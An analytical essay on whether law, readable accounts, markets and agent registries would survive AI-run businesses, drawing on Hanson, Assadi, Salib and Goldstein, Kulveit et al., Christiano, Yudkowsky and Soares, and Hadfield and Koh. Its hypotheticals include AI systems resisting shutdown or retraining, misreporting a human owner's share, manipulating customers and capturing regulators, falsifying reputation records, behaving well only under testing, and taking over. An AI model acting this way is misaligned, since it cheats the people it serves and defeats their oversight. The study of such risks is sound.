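The vending agents had no court that could hold them to a promise. AI systems that took over real businesses would start with the courts, accounts and property records that people already use. Four main things could happen to these institutions. The table applies each to the chair maker from the first example, which lost 10 on each batch, assuming AI systems run both the firm and its lender.

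| Outcome | What becomes of the chair maker's accounts |
|---|---|
| People can still read them | An outside accountant can trace the loss of 10 |
| They survive, but nobody can check them | The firm publishes a profit of 5 that no person can recalculate |
| Machines use something else | The lender's AI inspects the firm's AI, and neither writes accounts for people |
| Central control replaces the market | One system decides who gets timber, so there is no lender to inform |

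A market could also mix these outcomes. Mortgage records might stay readable while suppliers' software settles its disputes in a form people can't follow.

### Law that people and AI systems share

AI systems might keep existing law because it is useful to them. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether the robots obey a law that both sides accept. He compared this to moving abroad, where someone would look for a country in which she could prosper without fear of theft rather than study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once machines could do every job better, people would be like retirees choosing a country, with little work to sell but able to live well if the locals respected their savings. Hanson's argument requires the machines to keep the peace among themselves with the same law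 they apply to people.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than one that only traded with them. That is probably true, but a court can check whether an AI has paid its debts much more easily than it can check what the AI wants.

Hanson's comparison has another weakness. Workers respect pensions partly because they expect to grow old, but no AI system will turn into a person, so AI systems would need some other reason to respect people's property. Guive Assadi offers one in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution, and would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would then fear being next, and the economy would collapse.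 If AI systems could own property, he argues, a group of them that robbed people would create the same fear among the other AI systems, even after human work had lost all its value.

Assadi accepts that this would not restrain a single AI so far ahead that it needed nobody else. He puts the chance of runaway software improvement, which might produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 percent. AI systems could also agree to protect only each other's property, but he thinks this is less likely if they enter the economy gradually and work in firms alongside people.

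*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, to reduce the risk of violent conflict between AI systems and people. Today a company owns its AI system and can shut it down or retrain it if it pursues the wrong goals. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

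For example, suppose the first year of trade is worth 1 to each side, and each side values every later year at 80 percent of the year before. Trade that continues indefinitely is then worth 5 to each side. The table shows one side's total, with invented figures for peace and war.

| | Other side keeps the peace | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace without trading | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace and trade | 8 | 0 |
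| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts between people and AI systems, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. They don't rely on a single contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. The small contracts require people to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that people may still have a comparative advantage in some work even after AI systems can do all work better.

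These arguments are about whether people would keep what they own, but people also need to know how much they own. Suppose one person and nine AI systems each own a tenth of a company that earns 100. The company's AI pays each AI owner 10 but tells the person that her share is 6. The AI owners can check the books and she can't, so her underpayment gives them little reason to fear being cheated themselves. Assadi's argument therefore gives AI systems much less reason to avoid cheating people who can't read the accounts than to avoid seizing property openly.

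The contract rights Salib and Goldstein propose would protect her somewhat better. To sue, she must show what the company promised and what it paid, so contract rights give people a reason to insist on readable terms and records. They give no such reason to two AI systems that deal only with each other. She could also hire her own AI to read the company's books, which would help if it were independent of the company's AI and she could test it.

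If people keep this ability, they should continue to win some disputes against AI-run firms with the firms' own records. It would also be a good sign if lenders charged less to firms whose books an outside accountant can follow.

### Accounts that nobody can check

Companies could also go on publishing accounts and hiring auditors while people gradually lost the ability to check the results, without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's work and spending. In the United States, pay for work has long been about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. If AI systems did the work and made more of the purchases, firms would have less reason to consider what people want, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would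 have less reason to listen to its citizens.

People in this scenario might still live well on shares or public payments while having less and less say over what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". A shareholder might keep all her current legal rights, but if she couldn't follow the accounts, she wouldn't know when to vote against the directors.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes another way people could lose control of institutions that still seem to work. It is easier to tell a machine to increase something measurable, such as profit, than to achieve what the measure is supposed to stand for. Profit is a rough guide to whether a company gives its customers something worth more than it costs. But a system that pursued profit hard enough might make more of it by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, which would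 be Goodhart's law applied to a whole economy.

Readable accounts would not solve this problem. Suppose the chair maker's AI learns to sell its chairs for 110 by persuading people that their safe old chairs are dangerous. The new chairs still cost 100, so the profit of 10 is real, and an accountant could check every entry and find nothing wrong. The market normally stops a mistake by making it unprofitable, but this deception is profitable, so the lender would pay for more chairs.

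Laws could also lose their effect while people can still read them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who warned in 2021 that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find some tricks that people would never notice. AI systems may also write the laws. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, though anyone can read that law, so it is at most a mild case. Kolt is more worried that the AI systems drafting laws and deciding cases may run on the same few models. A judge's system might then approve a bad law because it shares the drafter's mistake, much as two valuation models from one supplier can produce the same wrong price. An AI could also write lenient rules for activities it takes part in.

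Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thought such a period would not last. He expected that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better systems and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had already lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because even an AI that does what its owner wants can help a firm replace the people who checked its work.

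If auditors started reporting fewer errors, the drop would be hard to interpret, because better software could be making fewer mistakes. It would be more worrying if firms corrected their accounts less often while still in business and creditors lost more when firms failed.

### Arrangements that only machines can read

Two AI-run firms that deal with each other thousands of times a day might have little use for a contract in English. If a lender's AI could see directly that a firm's chairs cost 100 to make and sell for 90, it could stop lending at once instead of waiting for the annual accounts. Errors might then be found sooner, which is a good reason to expect such arrangements and perhaps to want them.

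People could be left out, however. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), answers arguments like Assadi's. A farmer who takes a hen's eggs does not alarm his neighbors, because they don't think the hen owns them. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property but not people's. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AI systems could verify their trustworthiness. Two AI systems might also build a third to represent them both. People could not safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

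Assadi doubts that AI systems will understand each other so well. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that when two parties build an AI together, one could hide a back door in it. If AI systems have to judge each other by past behavior, they will still need records and reputations.

The comparison with hens seems to assume part of the conclusion, since hens, unlike people, have never owned property. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer with the example of a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They expect that people would soon hold nearly all the power there, whatever the laws said. This is persuasive if AI systems are as far ahead of people as people are of mice, but less so for a period in which people and AI systems still depend on each other. People could use that period to require records that both can read.

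Machine-made rules would cause the most trouble for people who still had to obey them. Kolt warns that AI systems could change rules faster than people can learn them, or give reasons that people can't follow. A rule might demand precautions that no person could take, or adapt to each situation so quickly that there would be no general rule to publish. AI systems could enforce such rules against even the smallest violation, and might punish people before they could challenge the rule in court. Kolt allows that machine-made law might also be more consistent. But Hadfield and Weingast's theory suggests that consistency among machine readers isn't enough if the people bound by the rules can't argue with them.

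The change would probably start between businesses, and it would be well advanced by the time an individual borrower needed an AI to find out what she owed. Firms might give lenders direct access to their software instead of financial statements, or sign contracts whose only complete version is code. If lenders charged less for direct access than for audited accounts, firms would have a reason to stop preparing the accounts.

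### Central control in place of markets

Markets could also shrink because central management improves. Hayek thought that no central office could gather what people on the spot know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model what happens if AI can gather it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain with two cafés, and ownership matters because it affects how much effort each party puts into the business.

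Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. Let α be the share of the value of that effort that she could get from her own café without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get 20 percent of the value alone, joint management would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This condition leaves out local knowledge. If only the manager knows what her neighborhood likes, the ovens are useless to headquarters without her, so in the model it is better for her to own them. But once software has learned the same things from sales data, headquarters can own the knowledge too, and the condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart, which analyzes detailed sales data centrally. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence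 for local managers, though they also discuss forces that could favor decentralization.

Hadfield and Koh add that AI could remove some limits on a firm's size. People pass on information slowly and may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI systems can share information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. If the chair maker became a division of a very large firm, it would have no lender of its own, and outsiders would see its loss only if headquarters published results for each division. A firm that made nearly everything itself would also have few market prices to use in calculating the loss.

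But Walmart's data come from customers who chose what to buy at particular prices, so a planner that abolished prices would lose much of the information that made central control attractive. More knowledge also doesn't give a central system a reason to admit mistakes. It could have all its managers' knowledge and still waste timber for years if nobody outside it could refuse to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a faster route. One AI might get so far ahead that it controlled the world, or several might merge into one. That AI wouldn't need to trade with anyone, and no accounting rule would help. They don't claim this will happen, and they call it hard to predict.

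Growing concentration would not by itself show that markets were disappearing, because many industries were already becoming more concentrated before current AI. A stronger sign would be a few firms replacing outside suppliers with their own AI systems while publishing fewer separate results. It would be worse still if governments stopped enforcing people's property claims.

### Names, records and liability for AI agents

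Several researchers want to build institutions for AI agents before any of these outcomes is settled. Hadfield and Koh begin with identity, which is easy to overlook because governments have recorded people's identities for so long. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE, mainly to collect taxes and draft soldiers. American companies have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. In September 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote that AI agents had no comparable system.

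The law could require each agent to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can't foresee much of what it will do. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person with assets a court can seize. If an agent with $10,000 caused a $1 million loss, though, the victim would recover only 1 percent, and whoever set up the agent would have a reason to limit its assets.

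Losing money might not deter an AI, because, as Kolt points out, its motives may be very different from a person's or a company's. He would prefer agents that treat the law as binding even when nobody threatens them, but it is hard to tell such an agent from one that only behaves well when someone is testing it. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats are also weak against an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down. They think AI systems need some rights before legal duties can have much effect, because those rights give them something to lose.

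Agents would also need a record of their past behavior. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Permanent records help people avoid cheats, but they can also lead everyone to deal with the few agents with long, clean histories. Agents might also falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records, but sometimes survives if players stay in the market for a moderate time. A record that gave the reason for each entry would let an honest agent, or its owner, challenge a mistake.

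Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI systems can produce either goods for people or more AI systems. Some "mutant machines" tend to multiply faster, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from the others. The mutants take over, the whole economy ends up making more AI, and people's consumption falls to zero. The model is extreme, but it suggests that inspecting an agent can matter for prices as well as for lawsuits.

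Identity is even harder to establish when AI agents can be copied. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue that designers should not simply reproduce human institutions, because these assume that a worker is one lasting person whose skills nobody can duplicate. In their simulation, 16 providers and 16 copies of the providers' planning software served 8 customers who needed 64 routes planned. They ran it under three sets of rules.

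| Status of the copy | Who owes the work | Who receives the payment |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy | The copy |
| Licensed software | A temporary program with no account | The original owner |
| Successor | The original and its copies together | Whichever one did the work |

The technical log was identical in all three cases, including the routes and the time each task took. Someone who had only the log could see what the software did but not whom to sue if a route was wrong. Every task succeeded, so the simulation couldn't show which rules work best when something fails. A successor also inherits its predecessor's commitments but not its money, and real debtors might try to exploit this.

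Gurney and Morstatter had each set of rules state in advance who owned what and who owed what, and a program checked the simulation against those statements. People could read such statements too if the designers kept them short. Gurney and Morstatter expect some institutions for agents to look unfamiliar, and they cite the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's result that a complete enough record of past dealings could replace money. But they accept that a search for new institutions might keep leading back to familiar forms such as auctions and contracts, which would suggest that these forms are not suited only to human limitations.

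Hadfield and Koh suggest that some AI agents may need licenses, as lawyers do, before they can work in finance or run important infrastructure. But regulators would struggle to test these agents. A crash test doesn't require knowing how the factory built the car, whereas a proper test of an advanced AI model requires its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. Governments may therefore have to limit that secrecy. Even then, companies could choose what to reveal, much as banks try to game official stress tests.

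### Who would pay for a readable version

A firm that keeps records people can check pays for them itself at first, but competition favors it if the records lower its interest bill by more than they cost. Suppose two AI-run chair makers each borrow 200, and one spends 3 a year on such records. If lenders trust the records and charge that firm 5 percent a year instead of 7, it saves 4 in interest and comes out 1 ahead.

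If the lenders' AI systems can inspect both firms equally well, both pay 5 percent and the readable firm is 3 worse off. It will probably stop keeping the records, even if they are worth more than 3 in total to small shareholders, employees and customers. Each of these people would rather somebody else paid for the records, as with the reasoned decisions that private judges produce too rarely. A law requiring every firm to keep readable records would prevent this, and customers and owners would share the cost. A firm in a country without such a law would still have an advantage.

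AI may make records very cheap to produce, because a model can turn a machine's log into plain English in seconds. But a summary from the same system that made the decision is weak evidence that the decision was right. People still have to check the summary against another source, and the firm may have to give up some profitable decisions that it can't truthfully explain. The cost of checking and the lost profits will not fall as quickly as the cost of writing.

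Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose to firms that give AI more control. That seems likely if a person must approve every decision, but outsiders can check accounts afterward. Suppose an AI makes 10 million decisions a year and a person can check one for $20. Checking them all would cost $200 million, while checking 1,000 chosen at random would cost $20,000. If at least 0.3 percent of the decisions were wrong, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including a mistake. Sampling works only if the checker can recognize a mistake, and a sample of this size would probably miss a single disastrous loan.

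Gurney and Morstatter note that agents may be able to choose how transparent they are, so a rule that favored readable agents could affect which kinds developers build. Governments could also pay for the checking, as they already pay for courts. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to spend that money on records that people can read.
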